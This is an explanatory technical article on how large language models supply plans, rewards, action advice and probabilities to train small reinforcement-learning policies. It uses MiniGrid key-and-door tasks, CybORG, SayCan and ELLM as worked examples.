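# Using large language models to guide reinforcement-learning agents and training small policies on that guidance

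## The problem: slow learners, costly advisers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a game, a simulated kitchen or a computer network. The environment returns a numerical reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. It can answer questions about keys, doors and kitchens without ever having used them. Since about 2022, researchers have used plans, rewards or advice from LLMs to train far smaller programs, each for a single task. *Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2026) surveys 125 works in which a language model intervenes in an agent's training.

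A small policy, the student, learns from a teacher made up of an LLM and any ready-made skills it can call on. Once training ends, the student should be able to run without the teacher. This setup is meant to address two problems. An agent that starts from nothing learns slowly when rewards are rare, and consulting an LLM at every step is slow and expensive.

### How an agent learns from reward

Most of the theory describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, written (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r is the reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy, π, maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of rewards from some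 moment onward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Learning means finding a policy with a high expected return. Two other quantities help in this search. V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s under its present policy, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows that policy.

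A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. After the agent plays for a while, the method raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. The advantage, roughly Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action was than expected, and a second network, the critic, estimates V. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common policy-gradient method in the work on LLM teachers, limits each update so that one lucky batch of experience cannot overturn the policy. It computes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the smaller of ρ × advantage and the same product with ρ clipped to the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a good action had probability 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 in that round does not increase the objective further.

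A value method learns Q, and its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. The deep Q-network (DQN) trains a neural network so that its output Q(s, a) moves toward the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Information about a reward thus travels backward from the state where it arrived to earlier states, one step at a time. DQN explores by acting at random a small fraction of the time. It stores past transitions in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of them. It computes its targets with a slowly changing copy of the network, so that they do not depend on the network's own latest output.

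### A room with a key and a door

The example throughout will be a small task from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds for testing agents. Farama's *Door Key* page gives the task's instruction as "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". The agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of tiles, each coded by object, colour and state. It has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, toggle (which opens the door), and two that have no use in this task, drop and done. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes the 8×8 version, in which a wall divides a six-by-six square into two rooms. The agent and key start in the first room, the goal tile is in the second, and the layout changes between episodes.

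The agent gets no reward for picking up the key or opening the door. It is rewarded only for reaching the goal tile, and the reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed). This is a sparse reward, one that arrives rarely and often only when the whole task succeeds. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives an example where the agent is allowed 640 steps and the direct path takes 18, for a reward of 0.9747.

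A rough calculation shows that an agent acting at random is unlikely to finish this task. With seven actions to choose from at every step, the chance of following one particular 18-step route is 1 in 7¹⁸, about 1 in 1.6 quadrillion. The chance of success is higher than that, because detours also count and the agent has 640 steps. Suppose, generously, that the agent occupies every floor tile of the first room, facing every direction, equally often. The two rooms have 30 floor tiles between them, so the first has about 15, which makes 60 combinations of tile and direction. At most four of these face the key, and the agent must then choose "pick up", which gives a chance of 4/60 × 1/7 per step, or once in 105 steps. Only one combination faces the door, so opening it takes another 420 steps on average. By then the agent has used 525 of its 640 steps and still has to go through the doorway and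 cross the second room. A real random walk does worse, since it keeps returning to tiles it has just left.

In MiniGrid's Unlock task, the agent only has to open a door. *From Actions to Words* (2025) reports that a random agent had a success rate of 0.00 on this task, over episodes that averaged 70 steps.

An occasional lucky success helps little. A success at step 600 earns a reward of about 0.16, and with γ at 0.99 the return credited to the agent's first action is about 0.0004, compared with 0.82 for the direct path. Nearly all of the 600 actions had nothing to do with the outcome, and the method has no way to identify the ones that did. Until the agent first succeeds, DQN's targets contain no reward to pass backward. PPO does no better. Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026) explain in *MIRA* that early in training the critic gives almost the same value to everything, so the advantages are near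 zero or noise and hardly push the policy in a useful direction. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained PPO from scratch on four key-and-door tasks of this sort, and it struggled even with the simplest.

### Why the LLM does not simply take over

Any current LLM can give the right order, key before door, so the obvious alternative to training a student is to let the LLM choose every action. *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026) tested this on CartPole, a simulation in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. GLM-5.3 balanced the pole for all 500 steps, a perfect score, but it generated 3.3 million tokens (pieces of words) and took 9.4 hours, more than a minute per push, for an episode that represents ten seconds of motion. In the same study, small networks trained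 with PPO completed the whole test batch for 27 control tasks in 147 seconds.

The CartPole simulator paused while the model responded, but many environments keep running. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) points out that game evaluations with such pauses hide the effect of the model's delay. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, measured that effect by running the same 100 visual minigames at different speeds. GPT-6 Astra, at a high reasoning setting, passed 9% of them live, 57% when the game ran 64 times slower, and 75% when it stopped between actions. So the model could solve most of these games but was usually too slow to pass them live. Each live attempt took 7.2 minutes and cost $4.50 on average. Astra passed 31% when it was allowed to write scripts that monitored the screen and clicked for it, which is a step toward handing the fast part of the job to something smaller.

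Zheng and colleagues put the trade-off in a formula. Let C be how well a system would do if time did not matter and Λ the loss it suffers from delay, so that its real performance is J = C − Λ. Then for teacher T and student S

J(T) − J(S) = [C(T) − C(S)] − [Λ(T) − Λ(S)].

Even if it makes worse decisions, the student is the better choice whenever the harm from the teacher's extra delay outweighs the benefit of its extra skill. The formula only adds up these effects and doesn't predict anything by itself.

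Delay also matters during training, even in a grid world that doesn't change until the agent acts. Aggarwal and Welleck report that agents of this kind often take more than ten seconds per action. A million training steps with one ten-second query each, run one after another, would take about 116 days.

In Zhou and colleagues' MiniGrid experiments, the teacher had 130 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the student had 24,000. At two bytes per parameter, the teacher needs 260 gigabytes of memory and the student 48 kilobytes, so only the student fits on a cheap controller. Nourzad and Joe-Wong also warn that an agent that has relied on the LLM at every step may cope badly if the LLM becomes unavailable, and that it inherits any false information the LLM generates.

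Another objection, raised by Zhou and colleagues in 2024, is that LLMs have neither trained on the task's reward nor gathered experience in its environment. That is still true of most LLMs, but it now limits them less. *OpenRUA* (2026) describes an LLM agent that, with no training on robot demonstrations, succeeded in 99.0% of trials on CaP-Bench, a set of robot manipulation tasks on which human-written programs average 82.6%. In Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, *ZeroHero* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 16.9 achievements on average. A policy with 12.6 million parameters, trained for that game by imitating an expert, reached 8.96. The inputs and test conditions differed, so the gap is only indicative, but it can't be assumed that a policy trained for the game will outplay an LLM.

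The case for deploying a small policy thus rests on speed, price, memory and independence. It is strong for a robot arm, a network switch or a game character that must act many times a second. For a task with a dozen decisions and no time pressure, letting an LLM make them may well be the sensible choice.

### What the LLM supplies, when, and what remains

An LLM can guide training in several ways. It may name subgoals, which are intermediate states or achievements such as holding the key. It may supply extra reward, either by writing a reward function or by judging recorded behaviour. It may also advise on actions or write the policy itself as a program.

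Advice often concerns options rather than single movements. An option is a reusable skill, such as "go to the key", that runs for several primitive actions. Zhou and colleagues gave their teacher five: explore, go to, pick up, drop and open. With these, the room takes five correct choices (go to the key, pick it up, go to the door, open it, go to the goal). Ignoring which object each option aims at, a random chooser gets all five right once in 3,125 tries, compared with once in 1.6 quadrillion for the single 18-step route. Much of the gain in such systems may therefore come from the options, which somebody had to build beforehand, so a fair test has to give the competing methods the same ones. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of learning with such skills, warn that a badly matched set of options slows learning or rules out the best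 behaviour. Their example is a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a door that sticks.

The cost of querying an LLM depends largely on when the queries are made. Consulting it before training or between runs is cheap. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) reports 150 rounds of designing observations and rewards for five tasks at a total LLM cost of $17.50. Consulting it during training costs more, because the number of queries can grow with the number of steps. Cheaper advisers may lower that cost. In *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Jev, a model that picks from a list of declared answers in a single pass instead of writing text. Training with its advice beat a standard learner across nine MiniGrid tasks and three Atari games. Two models of the same general kind did poorly when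 Zheng and colleagues had them choose every action. The better one scored 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.656 for PPO, so a model can be a useful adviser even if it is a bad controller. Some systems also keep the LLM on call after deployment, which means the student loses some of the independence that was the reason for training it.

What the student retains depends on the form of guidance. The most direct form is distillation, which trains a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs. A typical objective is L(task) + λL(distillation), where the first loss measures failure at the task, the second measures disagreement with the teacher, and λ sets the balance. Other forms change which situations the student encounters or what it is rewarded for, and it acquires the knowledge through ordinary reinforcement learning rather than by copying answers.

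| Form of guidance | In the key-and-door room | Usual time of consultation | What the student keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals and plans | "Get the key, open the door, reach the goal" | Before training or occasionally during it; sometimes at deployment | A policy practised in reaching the subgoals |
| Reward function as code | A program that pays a little for the first pickup and for opening the door | Before training and between runs | A policy trained on that reward; the code stays behind |
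| Reward from judgements | A verdict on which of two recorded attempts came closer to success | During training, or beforehand on stored recordings | A policy trained toward what the LLM preferred |
| Action advice | "Pick up the key", or probabilities over the five options | During training, often in the states the student visits | Copied choices, which reward may later correct |
| Policy as code | "If you hold no key, go to the key; otherwise go to the door" | Before deployment, in rounds of testing and revision | The program itself |

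These forms go wrong in different ways because they act on different parts of learning. Shahnazari and colleagues sort the field this way: plans mainly affect which states the agent explores, while rewards and verdicts change the target it learns toward. In the room, a plan that sends the agent to the wrong corner wastes steps but doesn't change the reward for reaching the goal tile. A reward function that gives points for every pickup is more dangerous, because an agent that lifts and drops the key for 640 steps may collect more than one that leaves through the door.

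## Describing the situation to the LLM and reading its answer

In the key-and-door room, the student receives coded tiles and returns the number of an action. An LLM takes text, and sometimes images, and returns text. The two therefore need an interface that describes the state, sets out the task and the allowed choices, and converts the reply into an action or a set of probabilities. A fault in any of these steps results in bad advice to the student, even if the LLM has all the knowledge the task requires.

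### Turning the state into text or an image

The simplest translation is a caption. Zhou and colleagues used a translator that lists the objects in view, for example "Agent sees a red key, a blue key, a blue door." A programmer has to write such a function for each environment and decide what the caption includes. This caption omits the objects' positions, which matters little if the LLM only picks options such as "go to the red key", because a ready-made skill finds the way. But an LLM that must choose between turning left and turning right needs those positions.

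Describing the state to the LLM took more work in Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*. Their environment, CybORG, simulates an attack on a company network of 13 machines, or hosts. The agent defends the network through actions such as isolating or restoring hosts. When the LLM received CybORG's raw output, a program could not reliably extract an action from its replies. The team therefore condensed the output, dropping details that might matter, such as each host's operating system. The best format depended on the model. On 100 test questions, one model scored 45.5 points when the state was given in JSON, a structured data format, and 18 when it was given in sentences, while another scored 22 with JSON and 35 with sentences. The LLM also favoured hosts labelled "enterprise" over the more important operational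 server, despite explicit instructions, so the team renamed the hosts "host1", "host2" and so on. It then favoured whichever hosts came first in the prompt, so the team sorted the list by importance.

An ASCII grid shows the room in typed characters, with an arrow for the agent and a legend for the objects. It preserves the layout, and the same function can generate the grid for every room in a game. Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, tried four encodings on BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks built on MiniGrid. They found the grid more reliable than sentences, coordinate lists or directions relative to the agent, though they give no scores for the comparison. *ASCII Art Turns LLMs into VLA Controllers* (2026) applies the idea to robot control. Its program converts the whole observation into a fixed-size,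 colour-aware grid of characters, so nobody has to extract a list of objects first.

If the model accepts images, the programmer doesn't have to write a description. In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Large Vision Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Luu and colleagues (2025) sent pictures of MiniGrid rooms to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model (an LLM that also accepts images). Acting on its own, the model succeeded in about 96% of attempts across four tasks.

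Other tests suggest that models often misread grids in pictures. Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, asked three models to copy out 15-by-15 grids. Claude Opus scored 83% when the picture showed typed characters and 30% when it showed filled squares, on a measure that counts both missed and invented squares. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *VisGym* (2026), GPT-5's success rate on symbolic tasks was often three to four times as high with ASCII as with pictures. On one task, matchstick equations, every model did better with pictures, probably because the ASCII version distorted the digits. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) reports that adding pictures to the text cut one model's accuracy on spatial puzzles from 10.2% to 2.8%. Newer models may well read grids better, since GPT-6 Astra could solve most of the visual minigames when they paused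 for it. Asking a teacher to copy out a few screens before training is a quick way to check whether it reads them correctly.

All three formats can give the LLM privileged information, meaning facts that the deployed student will not have. A caption function that reads the simulator's object list may mention a key behind a wall, and an ASCII map may show both rooms when the student sees only a seven-by-seven patch. Lee and colleagues gave their teacher a view of the entire room. It is unclear what Jain and Grossmann's LLM received, because their formula passes it the full state but their pseudocode passes it only the observation.

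A student can't copy a decision that depends on something it can't see. In Lee and colleagues' example, the door is to the agent's left, and the teacher model gives a probability of 0.8 to turning left, 0.05 to turning right and 0.15 to going forward. Suppose the door is outside the student's view and is on the right half the time, when the teacher gives 0.05, 0.8 and 0.15 instead. Both situations look the same to the student. Training usually minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the student does best by averaging the teacher's two answers to get 0.425, 0.425 and 0.15. It therefore learns to turn left and right equally often, although the teacher strongly favoured one direction each time.

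In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026) included in their CybORG prompts only what a human defender could realistically know. They left out the simulator's hidden state and the attacker's methods.

### The prompt and the reply

The prompt must also state the task and the permitted answers. Zhou and colleagues' prompt asks the LLM to summarise the scene, reason about what to do and then give its decision, and includes one example to show the format. The 2025 CybORG prompt gives each important host's distance from the operational server, defines six actions in a sentence each, and asks for one action on one host. *Ask the Expert* (2026), also on CybORG, lets the LLM recommend only analysing, cleaning or restoring a host, although the student has 145 actions. A program validates each reply before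 using it, and old advice about a host expires.

A better prompt alone can make a large difference. In their 2026 study, Tholl and colleagues kept the same eight-billion-parameter LLM but rewrote its prompt to include explicit rules and a fixed sequence of reasoning steps. The LLM's average reward over ten runs of 50 episodes rose by about 35%, to roughly 70. The team had revised the prompt repeatedly until the LLM did better in CybORG, so some of the gain may be specific to that environment. The method also requires the episodes used to test those revisions, although the student's training curve does not include them.

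Next, a program has to find the action in the reply. In both studies, Tholl and colleagues' parser first searches for valid names with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. If that fails, it picks the valid action and host closest in meaning to the reply. The 2025 study measured this similarity with BERTScore, a model that compares texts, and the scores could be misleading. When the right answer was to restore the compromised operational server, BERTScore gave 0.87 to a reply about allowing traffic on a different host. It gave only 0.76 to a reply that recommended patching a host when the reference answer was to analyse it, although the team considered both actions reasonable. Because the fallback always produces an action, the student receives a definite action even when the reply is muddled. Discarding muddled replies may be safer.

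### Getting probabilities instead of a single choice

A single action hides whether the LLM's preference was strong or nearly a tie. Many systems therefore ask for probabilities. If the LLM chooses among options, as in Zhou and colleagues' work, the teacher's probability for a primitive action a in state s is

π_T(a | s) = Σₖ Pr(k | c(s)) πₖ(a | s),

where c(s) is the caption, Pr(k | c(s)) is the probability that the LLM picks option k, and πₖ is that option's own policy. Say the LLM gives 0.7 to "go to the key" and 0.3 to "explore". If the first skill would now turn left and the second would move forward, the student's target is 0.7 left and 0.3 forward. If both would move forward, the target is forward with certainty, and the LLM's doubt disappears.

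One way to estimate Pr(k | c(s)) is to ask the LLM the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. This repeated sampling works with any LLM but is slow and imprecise. If an option has a probability of 0.05, ten queries will miss it about 60% of the time. Tholl and colleagues measured 3.69 seconds per reply in 2025, and at that speed 20 queries for a single state take more than a minute.

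The answers may also vary too little. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A in all 200 calls. Counting answers can still help, as it did for Zhou and colleagues' student in a room with two exit doors, but ten identical answers are weak evidence that the LLM is certain.

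Another way is to read the token logits, the scores an LLM computes for every possible next token. Dividing the scores by a setting called temperature, exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to 1 gives probabilities. This takes a single query. Jang and colleagues could read the scores of GPT-4o's 20 highest-scoring tokens, so the method isn't limited to open-source models, as Zhou and colleagues wrote it was. Jang and colleagues found the same lack of variety in these scores. On some tasks the top two differed by more than 14, which at the normal temperature of 1 means odds of over a million to one. A 70/30 split needs a gap of only 0.85, so producing one from these scores would take a temperature near 17, but GPT-4o's interface allows at most 2.

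Logits have other weaknesses. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads" describe the same event, so token probabilities partly reflect the choice of wording. In 2025 Tholl and colleagues read one set of probabilities for the action and one for the host, discarded all invalid tokens, and multiplied the two sets to get a weight for every action-host pair. This can give a high weight to a pair that the LLM was unlikely to choose. If the LLM is equally likely to recommend restoring host4 or analysing host2, then once it has written "restore", almost all the probability for the next word goes to host4, and the multiplication gives *analysing* host4 a weight of about one half.

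The third way is to ask the model to state the numbers, as Lee and colleagues did. They first prompted it for the positions of the agent and the door, and then for probabilities that sum to 1. This takes two queries per state and no access to logits. Jang and colleagues found stated distributions more accurate than counted answers. On 100 survey questions, the stated distributions were 0.22 away from real public opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, and the counted ones were 0.46 away. That result is little evidence of whether a stated 0.8 is the right degree of confidence in a left turn. In the example reply, the door is at row 8, column 5, and the agent is at row 6, column 7, facing up. The agent can get beside the door in five steps if its first move is a left turn, six if it is a right turn, and seven if it is a step forward. The model correctly gave turning left the highest probability, but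 it made going forward three times as likely as turning right, so the smaller probabilities mean little.

### Three kinds of wrong advice

Zhou and colleagues sorted their LLM's errors into three kinds:

- **Incorrect** advice is possible to carry out but makes the task fail, such as walking into lava.
- **Inefficient** advice is possible to carry out but unnecessary, such as exploring further after finding the right key and the door. It can use up the time limit.
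- **Inconsistent** advice is impossible to carry out, such as picking up a second key without first dropping the one in hand.

A program that knows the rules can reject inconsistent advice, but the other two kinds look like valid instructions. A better description of the state doesn't always help either. Given the caption with two keys and a blue door, an LLM may suggest picking up the red key, although only the blue one fits. The caption included both colours, but the LLM lacked the rule that the key must match the door.

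### Hints in the agent's observation

Jain and Grossmann added the LLM's advice to the agent's observation, so the agent could learn to follow or ignore doubtful suggestions. The observation o became {o, h, h_avail}, where h is the LLM's suggested action and h_avail is 1 when there is a fresh suggestion and 0 otherwise. Every five or ten steps, Llama 3 70B received an ASCII map, the agent's last five actions and the task, and returned an action. Between queries, h held a neutral value. The agent trained with ordinary PPO.

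Of 30 suggestions checked by hand, 73% were judged to match the best action and 76% to rest on a correct reading of the map. When the LLM had read the map correctly, its reasoning was sound 84% of the time. With only 30 cases, the true share of suggestions matching the best action could plausibly be from 56% to 86%.

They then trained agents on three single-room BabyAI tasks. The table shows final success rates with hints every five steps and the number of frames (environment steps) needed to reach a given success rate. The perfect hints came from BabyAI's planner.

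| Task | PPO alone | LLM hints | Perfect hints | Frames needed, alone and with LLM hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj: go to the only object | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.08 million and 120,000 (for 50% success) |
| OpenDoor: go to a specified door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 475,000 and 400,000 (for 50% success) |
| PickupLoc: pick up an object described by its location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% | Never reached, and reached (for 25% success) |

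The ninefold speed-up was on the easiest task. Final success improved most on the hardest task, with a relative gain of 71%. Giving hints every ten steps raised the success rate on PickupLoc to only 18.9%. Hints that named subgoals did not help, even when they came from the perfect planner.

Part of the gain on PickupLoc may come from hints telling the agent which object to fetch, since only the LLM read the written instruction in the runs shown here. When the agent also received the instruction, it scored 15.9% without hints and 20.4% with them, a gain of 4.5 points instead of 12.3.

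This agent probably still needs the LLM after training. Hints are an input to its policy, they continued throughout training, and the authors report no test without them. The agent learned to act on steps with no fresh hint, but the next hint was never more than a few steps away. The success rates therefore describe the policy and the LLM together. Running the trained agent with h_avail fixed at 0 would show how well it performs without hints. Training also takes a million LLM queries, since it runs for five million frames with a hint every five steps.

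Agents don't always learn to use a teacher's hints. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025) added a teacher's recommendation to the agent's observation in CybORG. They encoded it in three ways, none of which noticeably improved on PPO in ten runs of 500 episodes. Their teacher was a trained reinforcement-learning agent, so an LLM's mistakes can't explain the result. The agent apparently never learned which action each code stood for. Learning this is harder in CybORG, which has many pairs of actions and hosts, than in a grid world with seven actions.

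### Guidance that never becomes text

*LaGO* (Liu, Huang and Wu, 2026) passes guidance through latent representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes internally, instead of using captions and parsing. Small trainable layers convert each numerical state and action from an expert's recorded attempts into vectors of the kind the LLM normally receives for words. The LLM processes these vectors together with a written task description, and a new output layer converts the result into probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the added layers to predict the expert's next action, while the LLM's weights stay fixed.

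The resulting model guides a separate student, which minimises the ordinary PPO loss plus a weighted distillation loss. With discrete actions, the distillation loss is −log π(a_K | s), where π is the student's policy and a_K is the action that the LLM-based model predicts. This loss is large when the student gives a_K a low probability. The student takes only the state as input, so unlike Jain and Grossmann's agent, it can run without the LLM.

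With Llama 2 7B, average success rose from 15.1% to 27.2% on CLEVR-Robot, where the agent pushes five balls into position, and from 2.7% to 15.2% on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The comparison favours LaGO, which had expert recordings that plain PPO did not. In the key-and-door room, such recordings would contain the solution that exploration fails to find. Liu and colleagues did show that the choice of LLM matters, because with the smaller TinyLlama the student sometimes did worse than plain PPO. On Meta-World, the trained student also did worse than the LLM-based model controlling the arm directly, though that model has seven billion parameters and the student about 57,000.

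## Subgoals and plans for the student to follow

A plan stays useful for longer than advice about a single action, which is out of date within a step or two. In the key-and-door room, the plan "get the key, open the door, reach the goal" holds for a whole episode, so an LLM has to supply it only once. The student still has to learn how to carry out the plan, since it doesn't specify individual actions, such as which way to turn.

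### From a plan to a training signal

Most systems of this kind work in four steps:

1. The LLM reads a description of the situation and proposes subgoals g₁, g₂, …, g_N.
2. At every step, a test checks whether the agent has reached the current subgoal. For "get the key", a simulator can look up what the agent is carrying. Once the test succeeds, the next subgoal becomes the current one.
3. The policy receives the current subgoal along with its observation. This makes it a goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | o, g). Standing on the same tile, it may turn left when g is the key and move forward when g is the door.
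4. The agent may earn a bonus for reaching the subgoal, on top of the environment's own reward.

*Words as Beacons* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues, 2024) sets the reward at each step to r = r_env + α r_g, with α = 0.2. When the agent reaches a subgoal, r_g is 1 − t_g/t_max, where t_g is the number of steps it took and t_max is the step limit.

In the room, an agent acting at random picks up the key about once in 105 steps, by the generous estimate given earlier. With a limit of 640 steps, a pickup at step 105 earns a bonus of about 0.17. Discounted back to the first action at γ = 0.99, this is worth about 0.06, compared with 0.0004 for a success at step 600. The agent also earns the bonus in most episodes but almost never completes the task. PPO and DQN can therefore learn from the bonus in the first hours of training, and once an agent can fetch the key, it reaches the door far more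 often.

### SayCan: what is useful and what is possible

SayCan, an early system for robots, used an LLM to choose among skills the robot already had. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the problem that an LLM asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that has none. The robot had a fixed set of short skills, each with a label such as "find a sponge". The LLM scored every label by how likely that text was as the next step, rather than writing a plan freely.

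A second number comes from a value function, trained by reinforcement learning, that estimates how likely each skill is to succeed from the robot's current position. If a skill earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, its expected return is its probability of success. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product. This assumes that a failed skill makes no progress and that a successful one makes progress with the probability the LLM gave it.

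Suppose somebody has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Skill | LLM's preference | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

With the LLM's scores alone, the robot would try to grasp a sponge that isn't there, and with the success estimates alone, it would go to the table. SayCan multiplies the two scores and selects "find a sponge", which has the highest product. It then adds that step to the prompt and scores the skills again. With the sponge now in view, the estimated chance of picking it up rises, so SayCan selects that skill next. The loop ends when "done" has the highest product.

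With PaLM, an LLM with 540 billion parameters, the system chose a correct sequence for 84% of 101 instructions in a mock kitchen and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, it chose a correct sequence for 81% and carried out 60%. Without the success estimates, correct planning in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The steepest drop, from 64% to 18%, was on 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current situation. The LLM caused 65% of the errors, often by stopping after it had brought one of two objects, and wrong success estimates caused the rest. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for a drawer, the system planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but completed only a third of them, because the skills failed when chained.

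SayCan trains no student on its plans. The skills existed beforehand, and the robot needs the LLM for every choice.

### ELLM: rewards for plausible goals

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) uses the LLM's suggestions as a source of reward. Its method, ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), trains an agent before it has any task. Older methods for this stage reward the agent for seeing something new, so it can endlessly earn reward from things that don't matter, such as new arrangements of furniture.

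In ELLM, a program describes the agent's surroundings in words and an LLM suggests things to do, such as "chop tree" or "drink water". After each action, a second program describes what the agent has just done. A sentence encoder, a network that turns text into a vector, processes this description and each of the k suggestions. The reward is

r = maxᵢ similarity(description of the step, gᵢ) if this exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise,

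where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. ELLM drops any suggestion that the agent has already achieved in the same episode. The agent learns by DQN.

The team tested this in Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements. They replaced its all-purpose "do" action with combinations of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260. Most of these are pointless, such as drinking a furnace, so common sense was more useful than in the original game. They also made fighting and building a table easier. ELLM's agent unlocked about six achievements per episode. An agent rewarded from the game's true list of achievements unlocked nine, and three novelty-seeking methods each unlocked fewer than three.

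About 65% of the LLM's suggestions were sensible and achievable, but a third of the goals for which the agent earned rewards made no sense. Some of the guidance came from the researchers, whose two worked examples in the prompt named seven actions, including six of the ten sensible ones that the agent earned rewards for. Another prompt gave more detailed instructions but listed only two example actions. With it, the share of good suggestions fell to 34%, but the agent explored about as well in a preliminary test. The quality of the suggestions therefore matters less than one might expect, at least when the agent can choose among several.

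Policies trained this way did poorly when Du and colleagues continued training them on a specific task, perhaps because the rewards became much rarer. Training a new agent that took half of its exploratory actions from the old policy worked better. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven test tasks. On average, the best version was goal-conditioned and received the necessary subgoals in order. During pretraining, however, showing the agent its goals made no significant difference, possibly because it could infer them from its observations.

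The other test was Housekeep, in which a simulated robot tidies a room with five misplaced objects. The LLM answered yes or no to whether each object belonged in each place, so the team could store and reuse the answers. It recognised 88–94% of the wrong places, but only 50–88% of the right ones. ELLM's agent did better than the novelty-seeking agents in three of four rooms, and its lead was largest in the two rooms where the LLM was most accurate. A better LLM also helped in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), a later method tested in Crafter, where GPT-4's hints produced a better agent than GPT-3.5's.

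### An ordered plan in MiniGrid

ELLM's goals need not contribute to any particular task, whereas Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues asked an LLM for an ordered sequence of subgoals that completes one task. The LLM received the complete grid as a matrix of symbols, while the student saw the usual seven-by-seven patch. They first asked the LLM about MiniGrid, then explained the symbols and had it describe the scene, and finally requested the subgoals in order, each with an instruction and coordinates. They excluded instructions about movement, so the plan consisted of objects to interact with, and the student had to learn how to reach them.

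The team gave the student its current subgoal in three forms:

- A **positional** subgoal is a pair of numbers for the distance to the target along each axis.
- A **representation-based** subgoal uses the code in which the student already sees objects. A locked yellow door is (4, 4, 2), for door, yellow and locked.
- A **language-based** subgoal is a vector of 384 numbers that a sentence encoder computes from text such as "Go to the key".

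They compared Llama 3 70B, Qwen 1.5 72B and DeepSeek Coder 33B on 1,000 layouts of each of six tasks. The table gives the percentage of subgoals with the right position and, after the slash, the percentage with the right object.

| Task | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoomN2S4 | 92 / 93 | 71 / 56 | 33 / 26 |
| MultiRoomN4S5 | 54 / 55 | 36 / 35 | 12 / 16 |
| KeyCorridorS3R3 | 97 / 98 | 98 / >99 | 33 / 91 |
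| KeyCorridorS6R3 | 91 / 93 | 88 / 96 | 37 / 76 |
| ObstructedMaze1Dlh | 99 / 99 | 67 / 74 | 43 / 74 |
| ObstructedMaze1Dlhb | 45 / 49 | 41 / 48 | 23 / 52 |

The models did well when the plan followed a familiar logic, such as fetching a key for a locked door, but badly when they had to use the map to work out the order in which the rooms connect. Whole plans fail more often than single subgoals. On MultiRoomN4S5, Llama got 54% of positions right but got all four right in only 18% of layouts. On the hardest maze, it produced no fully correct plan in 1,000 attempts.

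Training takes hundreds of thousands of episodes, too many to query the LLM at the start of each one. The team therefore replaced the LLM with a surrogate, a program that imitates its error rate. An "oracle", which could be a human expert, supplied the ideal subgoals for the 1,000 layouts, and the team measured how often and how far each LLM's subgoals differed from these. During training, the surrogate gave the correct subgoals, except that it replaced some with a wrong object or position at the measured rate.

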